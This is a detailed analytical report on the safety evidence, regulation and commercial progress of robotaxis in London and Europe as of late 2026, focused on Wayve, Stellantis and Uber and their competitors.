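| Road death (Britain) | One per 206 million miles | 750 times the average | 620 million | 750 years |

The British comparison is slightly unfair to Wayve. Most collisions involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in an injury collision nearly twice as often as the table implies. Correcting for this would reduce the 12 to about 7. London's streets are also busier than the average British road. Neither adjustment would make one year enough.

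Good software could also fail such a test through bad luck. Software exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 10 million miles without an injury collision, and software five times as safe would have a 55% chance. After one collision, the upper limit rises from 3 ÷ N to about 4.7 ÷ N, so the fleet would need to drive over 50% more miles to reach the same limit.

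At the same daily mileage, a larger fleet of 5,000 cars would cover 620 million miles in a little over two years. But a regulator would have to allow thousands of driverless cars on the road before this evidence about deaths was available. Wayve also updates its models month by month, so the software would change during that time. Miles driven by an old version are still useful evidence if someone can show that the new version is similar.

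### What a safety driver does to the numbers

All these calculations assume that nobody is at the wheel. With a human at the wheel, as in driver assistance, a year without crashes in London would put an upper limit only on the crash rate of the software and the human together.

Takeovers provide more information than crashes because they happen much more often. Suppose safety drivers took over more than 800 times in 821,000 miles, and engineers replaying each case in simulation concluded that 16 would have ended in a collision. Without a driver, the cars would have crashed about once every 51,000 miles. If the simulation missed half the collisions and the true number was 32, they would have crashed about once every 26,000 miles. This estimate depends heavily on the simulator, so evidence that its predictions are reliable may matter more than another few hundred thousand miles of testing.

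A safety driver can also make the record look worse, by taking over clumsily and causing a crash the software would have avoided. Chen and Shladover treated supervised and driverless cars as separate groups when they compared crash rates in San Francisco in 2024, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Wayve's London record belongs in the supervised group.

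### What Wayve has disclosed about takeovers and crashes

Wayve's public figures mostly measure distance and improvement. According to kvynlim, the 2025 roadshow covered 1.45 million kilometres, or about 900,000 miles, in 46,347 hours. That distance is slightly more than the London fleet would drive in a year, so the unpublished takeover records would be very useful.

The same compilation reports that 100 hours of American training data improved the model fivefold and 500 hours improved it 40-fold, but it doesn't give the measure or the starting value. If the measure was distance between takeovers, a 40-fold improvement could take the model from one mile to 40, or from 100 miles to 4,000. A careful driver could supervise either car, but neither figure would be close to good enough for operating without a driver.

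OECD's *Robotaxi Trials in London Raise Safety Concerns Amid AI Deployment* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, classed the London trials as a hazard in June because it found no reports of harm. The entry predates the passenger service and is not based on a search of crash records. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, so their files are a better place to look for any serious crashes during Wayve's American drives.

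### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has the kind of evidence that Wayve lacks. Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 that compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to those of human drivers, across eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and that injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

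Insurance claims support these results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Much of the human driving in such comparisons is in old cars without automatic braking, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent cars with driver assistance.

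The main weakness is the comparison with human drivers. People don't report every minor crash, while Waymo has to report far more of its own, so researchers must estimate the missing human ones. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, which makes it hard to find data on human driving on the same streets at the same times. Waymo's own staff also did much of the research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types, using all the companies that report to the American regulator. It can't give crash rates, but its results for junction and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

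The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The American rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.25, a company would need to drive 240 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a worse-than-average rate. The peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles, less than a quarter of that. Waymo passed 200 million in February 2026 and has driven well over 240 million by now. But one fatal crash, even if another driver caused it, would raise the requirement to about 380 million.

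Waymo's results show that driverless taxis can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in some American cities, but they don't measure Wayve's safety. The two companies' cars differ in their maps, sensors and safety checks, and Waymo's record doesn't show how much each contributes to safety. Waymo's staff also have years of practice in helping driverless cars.

The safety of driverless taxis can depend greatly on the company running them. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, which had a good record on the same streets. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path by another vehicle.

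## What do British and European rules allow?

Britain and the European Union both allow driverless taxis, but a company needs approval for the car and separate permission for the service. Companies have been able to apply for a British permit since 15 May 2026. As of early December, no permit had been made public, so Wayve and Uber still need a licensed driver in every London car. In the EU, a single approval can cover a Stellantis robotaxi in all 27 countries, but each country decides whether and where it may carry passengers.

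### The Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but much of it is not yet in force. The government plans to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

To count as self-driving under the Act, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road to step in. A "hands off, eyes on" system should fail this test, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The Level 2++ cars that Stellantis plans would therefore not be self-driving in British law, however much of the journey the software handled, and nor would a taxi that still needs a safety driver.

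The Act leaves the standard for "safely" to principles that the transport secretary must write, rather than setting a number. Under section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, these must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make roads in Great Britain safer.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. If careful drivers cause injuries half as often per mile, a fleet would need 20 million injury-free miles to rule out a higher injury rate than theirs, compared with 10 million to rule out a higher rate than the average driver's. The choice of comparison could therefore matter as much to Wayve as a large improvement in its software. The government was still consulting on the principles in 2026.

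PACTS (2024), a road-safety body that advises Parliament, welcomed the standard as "a high bar". It also drew attention to a planned fairness principle, under which self-driving cars should not make things worse for vulnerable road users. Total injuries could fall even if injuries to cyclists rose. If robotaxis prevented 100 injuries to people in cars but caused 20 more to cyclists, the total would fall by 80.

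### Who is liable after a crash?

The main law on compensation is the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays for an accident that a self-driving car causes while driving itself. If a driverless taxi knocked down a cyclist in Brixton, she would have to show that the taxi caused the accident, but not whether the fault lay in a Stellantis sensor, Wayve's model or Uber's maintenance. The insurer would pay her and could then try to recover the money from whichever company was responsible, though the three companies could still dispute which one that was.

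Criminal liability depends on whether anyone is in the driving seat. The 2024 Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for someone who sits there while the car drives itself and may have to take over. That person is generally not guilty of offences that result from the way the car drove. The protection can continue briefly after she takes over. Suppose the software pulls out in front of a motorcycle and hands back control a second before the collision. She is not guilty of an offence that results from the software's mistake, provided she then does what a careful and competent driver would.

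A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, and its passengers have no responsibility for how it drives. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, describes three legal roles in which companies will carry that responsibility from 2027. Stellantis, Wayve and Uber have not said who would take which role, so the last column is a guess based on their jobs in the June memorandum.

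| Role | Responsible for | Likely company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Making sure the car meets the self-driving standard, and keeps meeting it | Wayve or Stellantis |
| No-user-in-charge operator | Maintenance, and detecting and dealing with problems on a journey | Uber or a fleet contractor |
| Permit holder | The passenger service, including safeguarding and accessibility | Uber |

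One company can hold more than one role. Until the full system starts, the permit holder and its partners must cover all of this work between them, including software updates.

### How a London car could lose its safety driver

The government brought the permit part of the Act into force early so that it could learn from small pilots. To run without the driver that their minicab licences require, Wayve and Uber would have to go through roughly these steps:

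1. They discuss the car, the software and their business plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the government's self-driving unit.
2. They get the vehicle approved and registered for the road, if it isn't already.
3. They apply to the VCA for a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it can't follow. The obvious one is a 1986 regulation against leaving a vehicle unattended.
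4. They ask the transport secretary to list the vehicle as capable of safely driving itself.
5. They apply to the DVSA for an automated passenger services permit, and the DVSA asks Transport for London (TfL) for its consent.
6. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

The third and fourth steps contain most of the safety assessment. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) again uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and includes a safety case in the evidence. Officials can also ask for a demonstration. They check that simulation was suitable for how the developer used it, which will matter a lot for Wayve. Control room staff may advise the car but may not drive it.

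An application that relies on a safety driver, even one who only watches the road, does not qualify as a driverless pilot. Wayve therefore can't use the scheme to reduce takeovers gradually from one a day to one a month. Before the first pilot passenger gets in, Wayve has to convince officials that the car needs no takeovers. It can still improve the software under its present licences, and British trial rules allow the person ready to take control to be outside the car. A remote safety driver could be a halfway step in testing, but the car would not legally be driving itself.

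The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). A company has to apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, Uber would have to apply between the sixth and tenth months, with at most ten months of driverless service to show.

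During a pilot, the operator must notify officials of the most urgent safety incidents within 24 hours of learning of them, and report others within 30 days or at agreed intervals. The DVSA can suspend or withdraw the permit. If a robotaxi stops in a bus lane, the fine goes to its registered keeper, as it would for any other vehicle.

### What Transport for London decides

TfL has six weeks to give or refuse consent. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. For example, if the DVSA asked on 1 March 2027, TfL would have until 11 April. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the legislation gives the company no specific right of appeal.

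The VCA judges whether the car can drive itself, so TfL doesn't have to. TfL has wide discretion over almost everything else, and can consider how many cars the company wants, where they would go, what they would do between trips, and whether the service fits the mayor's transport strategy. Since TfL can formally answer only yes or no, any bargaining has to happen before TfL receives the request.

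Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told London Assembly members that TfL can't put conditions on a permit and has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). She is right about enforcement, but the government's guidance gives TfL more influence than this suggests. A company needs TfL's consent again if it wants to add cars later, so TfL could agree to 50 robotaxis and then refuse another 500.

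This is more control than TfL has over ordinary minicabs. The government has repeatedly refused to let licensing authorities limit minicab numbers, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. TaxiPoint expects the 15-car limit on Wayve's trial to prompt new calls for a cap. Mayor Sadiq Khan is lobbying for more powers over automated vehicles and has raised the possibility of a limit, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A written power to set a cap would be clearer and easier to defend in court than a series of refusals.

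The London Assembly Transport Committee went further in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), asking the government to let TfL issue the permits itself. Connick, a civil servant in the self-driving unit, had already written in June that the government had no plans to move permitting from a national agency (*Automated passenger services permitting in London*, 2026). Connick argued that a national agency applies the same safety standard everywhere and can build up expertise, and that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had recommended this arrangement. I think the case for national control is strong for testing the software, since cyclists need the same protection in every city. It is weaker for fleet size and empty driving, whose effects depend on how crowded a city's roads are.

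Companies could run driverless food or shopping deliveries without TfL's approval, as TfL commissioner Andy Lord acknowledged in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. These deliveries would add to traffic, as driverless taxis would.

### Drivers and disabled passengers

Private hire drivers told the committee they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". London's cab drivers had asked for protection in 2025, warning that robotaxis might run them "off the road", according to Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*. The rules don't require the DVSA to protect existing jobs, but TfL can consider its own taxi policy when it decides on consent, so the drivers have more to gain from lobbying the mayor than from objecting to the safety case. The committee wants TfL to seek funding for a fair transition and proposes retraining.

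The law gives disabled passengers less than the government has promised them. Highways News' *Applications open for operators to join UK self-driving vehicles pilot scheme* quotes the minister responsible, Simon Lightwood, saying that self-driving vehicles would open up "independent travel for disabled people and older adults". A blind passenger who can find and enter the car alone could benefit in this way. But the committee found that the vehicles on trial in London can't take wheelchairs, and without a driver nobody would be there to help passengers in or out.

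Under the Act, officials must consider whether a permit would improve their understanding of how to design services for older and disabled people, and the permit holder must report on what it does for them. Neither duty requires vehicles to have a ramp. TfL requires ramps in all of London's black cabs, and it could also tell permit applicants in advance that it will refuse consent for a fleet with no accessible cars.

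The committee was also unconvinced by operators' plans for passengers who are assaulted or fall ill, and heard of poor coordination with emergency services. It questioned whether American safety results would carry over to London's streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, disputed some of the operators' safety claims in his evidence. The DVSA doesn't have to act on these doubts, but they may affect the guidance TfL is writing for applicants.

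### Has anyone applied for a permit?

According to Wright, none of London's three prospective operators had formally applied by mid-October. The three are Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and the Lyft-owned app Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu. But in July the trade association techUK (2026) had written of "pilot applications now under consideration" by TfL. Wright's account is later and more specific, and techUK may have meant the informal talks that come before an application.

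There are two main explanations for the delay. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was holding companies back by not producing its guidance. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames infighting at TfL, limits in the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. The missing guidance makes applying riskier, since a company could spend months on an application and then learn that TfL objects to the number of cars. But companies can still apply without the guidance. If TfL were the only obstacle, a company confident in its safety case could have submitted it and started the technical assessment.

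The politics have also changed. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as "notably enthusiastic" about robotaxis and Andy Burnham's team as apparently uneasy about the pace. Even if ministers were supportive, Wayve and Uber would be unlikely to complete every step before 2027.

### Wayve's agreement with the government

On 12 May 2026, three days before permit applications opened, Wayve signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Business and Trade (2026). One aim of the agreement is to make Britain "Europe’s first market for self-driving services". According to *UK signs self-driving technology agreement with Wayve* (Vimal, 2026), the agreement is non-binding and covers joint research on safety assurance, large-scale simulation and fitting self-driving systems to production vehicles.

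Wayve's partnership with the UK government doesn't give it a permit or an easier safety test. EVMagz's *Wayve signs UK government partnership on self-driving vehicle deployment and safety research* reports that Wayve has agreed to share with regulators what it learns from trials, which may be the most useful part of the agreement. If this includes its takeover records, which the agreement does not appear to guarantee, officials could have much better evidence than the public does.

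One government department is promoting Wayve, the state-owned British Business Bank has invested in it, and another department's agencies will assess its cars. Different people do these jobs, and TfL, which can refuse consent, answers to the mayor rather than to ministers. But officials could more easily defend a permit for Wayve if they published their reasons for granting it.

### European approval for a Stellantis robotaxi

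In the EU, a carmaker normally gets type approval before selling a model. An authority in one member country examines the design, and the other countries accept its decision. The carmaker can then build the model without having each car examined. Regulation 2022/1426 extended this system to cars that drive themselves within a defined area or along a fixed route, and to automated parking. The authority reviews the safety case, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must also report on safety after the vehicles enter service.

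As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A fleet of 5,000 identical robotaxis would therefore have to be registered over four calendar years. Stellantis could double the pace by offering two types, such as its medium van and a small car. The European Commission promised in 2025 to remove the limit in stages, first for automated parking, which is irrelevant to robotaxi makers, and then for other uses in 2026.

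A factory-built vehicle suits this system well. Stellantis could submit one design that already includes the sensors, backup brakes and Wayve's software, instead of seeking approval for cars converted afterwards. But the approval would cover only that combination. If Stellantis replaced Wayve's software with Pony.ai's, it could reuse much of its evidence about the brakes and steering but would need a new assessment of the driving. Wayve's frequent updates raise a similar but smaller problem, because a significant change to approved software can require an extension of the approval.

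A company needs more than type approval to run a taxi service. In Germany, which has allowed Level 4 vehicles in defined areas since 2021, the responsible state authority must also approve the area where the cars will drive. A technical supervisor must be available to authorise a manoeuvre or shut the car down remotely, and a company carrying paying passengers needs a passenger-transport licence. So if Stellantis obtained EU approval for a van in Italy, Uber could use it in Hamburg without repeating the vehicle approval, but it would need approval for the operating area there and a separate approval for one in Munich.

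EU approval also doesn't carry over automatically to Britain, which has run its own system since Brexit. The Department for Transport expects that vehicles without a steering wheel and a driver's seat can't get approval under current British rules, so Stellantis should probably keep both in any robotaxi it wants to bring to London soon.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

A new United Nations regulation could reduce this duplication. Britain, the EU countries and Japan belong to a 1958 agreement under which they recognise each other's approvals for equipment that meets UN standards. Negotiators finished a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and planned a vote for June. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so on that timetable nobody could use the new one for an approval before about January 2027.

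Britain already uses the draft as a benchmark. The pilot guidance refers to it for the driving task, data recording, simulation and the safety case, and Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles* describes "heavy reliance" on it in the special-order process. Wayve and Stellantis could therefore prepare much of the same evidence for London, Hamburg and Tokyo, though they would still need local permission in each city.

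### Hands-off driver assistance

The Level 2++ cars come under a different UN rule, Regulation 171, because a human is still driving. The regulation has been in force since September 2024. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and warn her if she looks away for more than about five seconds. The manufacturer must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

A 2025 amendment allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but not on city streets. This is a problem for Level 2++, whose main selling point is hands-off driving in cities. A carmaker can sell a version that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in cities, wait for a further amendment, or seek a special EU exemption for new technology. With an exemption, one country provisionally approves the system and others can choose to accept that approval. The restriction won't affect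 Stellantis at first because it plans to launch its Wayve-based system in North America.

### Japan and the United States

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and the prefecture's public safety commission approves the operation, so the Tokyo pilot would need both approvals before removing its safety drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards without prior government approval, and the states decide who may operate them without a driver. California requires one permit for driverless operation and another for charging passengers, while some states require much less.

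## Where do Wayve and Stellantis stand in Europe's robotaxi race?

Wayve is ahead of most rivals in Europe because Londoners can already pay to ride in its cars, but every car still has a safety driver. Stellantis is well behind, with vehicle designs and partners but no publicly known robotaxi carrying passengers. The leader is probably Verne, a Croatian company that runs a paid service in Zagreb with Chinese software and began test rides without a driver in September. As of early December 2026, no company appears to sell driverless taxi rides to the general public anywhere in Europe.

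### Measuring progress

Five facts about a robotaxi service are worth more than any announcement:

- whether anyone can ride, or only staff and invited guests
- whether passengers pay
- whether a human is on board to take over
- how many cars are running
- how large an area they cover.

None of the five is enough on its own. Wayve covers nearly all of London but needs a safety driver in every car, and a company can remove the driver early by limiting its cars to one well-rehearsed route. A signed partnership does not count toward any of the five, so the June memorandum between Stellantis, Wayve and Uber has no row in the table.

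| Companies and place | Vehicle | June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verne, Pony.ai and Uber, Zagreb | Arcfox Alpha T5 | Paying public; operator on board; about 90 km² | Paid rides as before, now also on Uber; driverless tests for staff and guests; fleet of 30 planned |
| Wayve and Uber, London | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Tests only | Paying public; safety driver; up to 15 cars; all of London except airports |
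| Waymo, London | Jaguar I-Pace | 100 cars; driver at the wheel; no passengers | No driverless service on sale |
| Pony.ai, Bolt and Stellantis, Luxembourg | Arcfox SUV, according to one report | Tests announced | Five cars; operator on board; no public passengers |
| Baidu and PostBus, eastern Switzerland | Baidu RT6 | Testing stage | No driverless service on sale |
| Baidu with Lyft and with Uber, London | Baidu RT6 | Planned | No driverless service on sale |
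| WeRide, near Zurich | Nissan Ariya | Driverless permit held since November 2025 | No driverless service on sale |
| Volkswagen's MOIA, Hamburg | VW ID. Buzz AD | Tests with safety drivers | No driverless service on sale |
| Uber with Momenta and with Autobrains, Munich | Not stated | Planned | No driverless service on sale |
| Waymo, Munich | Not stated | Not yet announced | Mapping and supervised tests due since late August |
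| Tesla | – | No European robotaxi service | No European robotaxi service |

### Zagreb

Verne belongs to the Rimac Group, best known for electric supercars. Verne once planned to use its own two-seater with no steering wheel, but launched with a Chinese electric SUV. It opened paid rides to the public through its app on 8 April, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). Pony.ai supplies the driving software and Verne runs the service. The first service area covered about 90 square kilometres, including the airport, Just Auto reported.

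Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb had trained operators on board from the start, according to the company's launch statement in eMove360's *VERNE ROBOTAXI IN ZAGREB* (2026). When Uber added the cars to its app in August, each still had a licensed operator. This was the first time anyone in Europe could book an autonomous vehicle through Uber, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb*. Zagreb therefore had roughly the same service in April that London got in September, and Uber's first autonomous rides in Europe used software from one of Wayve's competitors.

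On 10 September, Verne and Pony.ai began carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The companies' release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), describes these as test rides for invited passengers, under approvals for testing. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote instead that passengers book the driverless rides through Uber. The release is the better source on this point, because the companies had good reason to announce a public service if they had one.

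The driverless cars follow a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, so the engineers can study every junction in advance. In October, Verne planned to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres, with its own employees as the first users, according to Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026). The fleet is to have 30 vehicles. Mrazović (2026), in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, reported that the driverless service was still being tested and should open to the people of Zagreb in 2027.

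Verne's paid service is small. It had completed more than 5,000 rides by 13 October, according to *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026), or about 27 a day since the launch. The cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres by 10 September, about 1,300 a day. If each car covered 100 to 150 kilometres a day, about nine to 13 cars were in service.

Those two totals also suggest that the cars often drove without customers. The cars covered 200,000 kilometres for 5,000 rides, or 40 kilometres per ride, but the 90-square-kilometre service area would be less than ten kilometres across if it were square. Most of the distance must have been testing, repositioning or driving to pick people up. This is normal for a new service, but it makes distance a poor guide to demand.

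Passengers gave the service an average of 4.7 out of 5. As with Wayve's early rides, this is evidence that passengers were comfortable, but the September release gives no crash or takeover figures. Pony.ai's stronger evidence comes from China, where it runs driverless commercial services in four large cities. It says it has driven more than 40 million kilometres worldwide in driverless mode. Pony.ai therefore already knew how to run driverless taxis before it tried to do so in Croatia, while Wayve does not yet have that experience to draw on in London.

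Verne still needs the city's permission to sell driverless rides. Croatia changed two laws in late 2024 to allow fully automated vehicles, but a local authority must set rules for where the cars can go before it can approve passenger services in its area, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!* By 3 December, Zagreb had only proposed its rules. The city wants to let fully automated vehicles use any public road open to motor vehicles, according to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026). The proposal applies to every operator, not just Verne, and sets no fleet limit or starting date for paid driverless rides.

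If Zagreb adopts the rule, Verne will have much easier local rules than Wayve has in London, where TfL approved 15 cars for one year. But the rule wouldn't remove the financial pressure on Verne. tportal's *Verne* (2026) reported in October that the company was ready to return €89.7 million it had received from Croatia's post-pandemic recovery plan, if it had to.

### Waymo's missed dates in London

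Waymo has far more experience of driverless taxis than any other company testing in London. It also has nothing on sale there. Its timetable slipped in stages:

- In October 2025, Waymo (2025) said it intended to offer rides in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel". Passengers would book in its own app, and a company called Moove would look after the fleet.
- In January 2026, it planned a pilot service for April and a full public launch as early as September, reported Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Even then, the dates depended on new regulations that the government expected in the second half of the year.
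- In April, instead of carrying pilot passengers, Waymo began testing its software with specialists at the wheel. Its staff had already driven tens of thousands of miles around London by hand, and its engineers had used the recordings to train the software in a simulated version of the city.
- In June, it had 100 cars in London, still with drivers and without passengers, according to a background note by the London Assembly (2026).
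- In mid-September, the month of the planned launch, it had none of the approvals it needed, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*.

Waymo needs the same approvals as Wayve, including TfL's consent. In July, TfL's strategy director said "I do not think we are in a rush to get the guidelines out". But neither company appears to have applied by mid-October, so officials had not rejected either one.

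In America, by contrast, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September and in Las Vegas two weeks later, just after a launch in Nashville on Lyft's app. More than 100,000 people had signed up for Las Vegas, compared with more than 140,000 for Wayve's service in the much larger London area. The Las Vegas cars had nobody in the driver's seat. Londoners had only a small chance of getting a Wayve car, and those cars had professional drivers in them.

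Wayve argues that a company can expand faster without HD maps, and Waymo did spend months mapping Las Vegas. That may be true of the engineering, but in London Waymo had 100 cars on the road by June and was still waiting for permission in December. Saving a few months on mapping would not have got its passengers into driverless cars any sooner. Wayve opened first because it used ordinary minicab licences and kept drivers in its cars, which had little to do with maps.

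### Switzerland, Hamburg and Munich

WeRide, a second Chinese company, got closest to a driverless public service in **Switzerland**. In November 2025 it announced a permit to run robotaxis without a driver in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, and planned to open them to the public in the first half of 2026. Baidu is working in eastern Switzerland with PostBus, the country's main rural bus operator, and they plan to start a regular service with up to 25 cars by the first quarter of 2027. Rural Switzerland has less traffic than central London, but robotaxis there could serve areas with few buses instead of competing with trains and cabs.

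Baidu also plans to enter London, and both Lyft and Uber have agreed to offer its cars there. Uber would then have two suppliers of driving software in the city where Wayve has its headquarters.

**Hamburg** is the least favorable comparison for Stellantis. Volkswagen, another European carmaker that wants to supply vans for driverless use, already has its ID. Buzz AD on the city's streets with safety drivers, through its subsidiary MOIA. Mobileye supplies the driving software. Stellantis and Wayve plan the same division of work, with a carmaker's factory-built vehicle and a specialist's software, but they have not reached public roads.

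**Munich** has attracted several companies but still offers few robotaxi rides. Uber announced in 2025 that it would test there with the Chinese company Momenta, and it has a second Munich project with Autobrains, an Israeli developer. Waymo followed in August 2026. It planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

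The headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) leaves out Croatia, an EU country where paid robotaxis had been running since April. It could still be right about driverless robotaxis, but only if Verne misses its 2027 date for launching them.

### Does Europe have a paid driverless service?

Europe probably has no fully autonomous passenger service yet. The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote in October that such services had "yet to be launched in Europe". The committee was concerned with London and may have missed a service elsewhere, but other evidence supports its statement.

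Zagreb has paid rides with an operator and driverless rides for staff and guests, but no paid driverless rides yet. Newspaper readers could easily miss this, because "Europe's first commercial robotaxi" in April and "Europe's first driverless robotaxi" in September referred to different rides.

WeRide's Swiss project is the likeliest exception. If its cars had been carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel by the summer, Pony.ai and Verne would have been wrong to call their September rides a European first. Companies are generous with the word "first", so this is only moderate evidence. (Driverless minibuses, which WeRide also operates, are a separate matter. They follow a fixed route, and a taxi passenger expects to choose the destination.)

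### Wayve's position

In June, Digital Journal's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) presented Wayve as racing to beat Waymo. Wayve was the first of the two to carry paying passengers in London, but neither company has reached the harder goal of carrying them there without a driver.

Even the first victory was small. Wayve and Uber launched with 12 cars, Kersley reported, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in London. If Uber assigned trips evenly, a passenger would get one of Wayve's cars about once in 3,750 trips, or about once every ten years for someone who took an Uber every day. People who want a ride in one can improve those odds through the signup list and the app's settings, but most Londoners who use Uber will not get one by chance.

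On the third measure, whether the cars carry a safety driver, Wayve is behind both Waymo and Pony.ai. Both have carried passengers in driverless cars outside Europe for years and can cite that experience to a European regulator. Wayve has not reported carrying a passenger anywhere without a safety driver, so an official assessing its safety case would be judging the company's first driverless service as well as London's first.

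Wayve's driver-assistance deals with Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz are an advantage that the five measures don't capture. But these deals are for cars in which the human driver remains responsible for the driving, so they don't improve Wayve's ranking in the table.

Uber's choice of suppliers helps show where Wayve stands, since Uber owns shares in the company and has inside knowledge of its software. Uber has chosen Wayve for London and Tokyo, but also Pony.ai for Zagreb, Momenta and Autobrains for Munich, and Baidu as a second supplier in London. Uber evidently thinks Wayve is good enough to offer to customers, but either doesn't think it is far enough ahead to ignore the others or doesn't want to depend on one supplier.

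### Stellantis's position

Stellantis's closest connection to a working robotaxi is through Pony.ai. It signed its first robotaxi agreement with the company in October 2025. Peugeot vans were supposed to take part in Pony.ai's Luxembourg tests, but the five cars there are reportedly Arcfox SUVs.

The Zagreb service makes that report more believable. Popa identifies the cars there as the Arcfox Alpha T5, fitted with the seventh generation of Pony.ai's system. Pony.ai already had a suitable Arcfox working on European roads, and sending more to Luxembourg would have been quicker than finishing fitting the system to a Peugeot. If the report is right, Stellantis's partner has made progress in Europe, but in another manufacturer's car.

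Stellantis could still benefit later. Pony.ai and Uber plan to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis across Europe, and they didn't name the manufacturer in their September release. The EU's limit of 1,500 cars of each type a year gives them a reason to use a second type. A Stellantis van would be an obvious choice, because it carries more people than an SUV and Stellantis has factories and repair shops in Europe.

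This is only a possible reason to order vans, and it would disappear if the European Commission lifted the limit. The companies have not needed EU approval in Croatia because they run under national rules. A small fleet can do this, but it needs a new set of permissions in each new country.

On the five measures, Stellantis has no public riders, fares, driverless operation, working fleet or service area, despite its four memoranda. The company's best argument is that carmakers normally develop a vehicle for several years before anyone can ride in it, and that its 2028 production plan with Nvidia was never meant to produce taxis in 2026. That is fair for the Nvidia project, but it doesn't apply to Luxembourg, where Stellantis had promised tests much sooner.

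### How far behind Europe is

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Six years later, Europe has no equivalent, and its robotaxi operations are much smaller than Waymo's.

| Company and place | Cars | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, United States | More than 3,000 | About 500,000 paid trips a week |
| Pony.ai, worldwide | Target of more than 3,500 by the end of 2026 | No total published with the target |
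| Verne, Zagreb | 30 planned | About 190 a week on average, April to October |
| Wayve and Uber, London | Up to 15 | Not published |

The American figures come from a TaxiPoint summary of research for the London Assembly's investigation. They date from earlier in 2026, before Waymo opened in more cities in September, and imply that each Waymo car makes about 24 paid trips a day, while Verne's whole fleet has averaged 27. Waymo's American cars complete as many trips in under two hours as Verne did in its first six months.

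China is at a similar stage to the United States. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai aims to have a larger fleet by the end of 2026 than the American fleet in the table. Pony.ai may miss that target, and some of its cars will be outside China. Even so, the 45 cars that London and Zagreb would have together at full strength are little more than 1% of Pony.ai's target.

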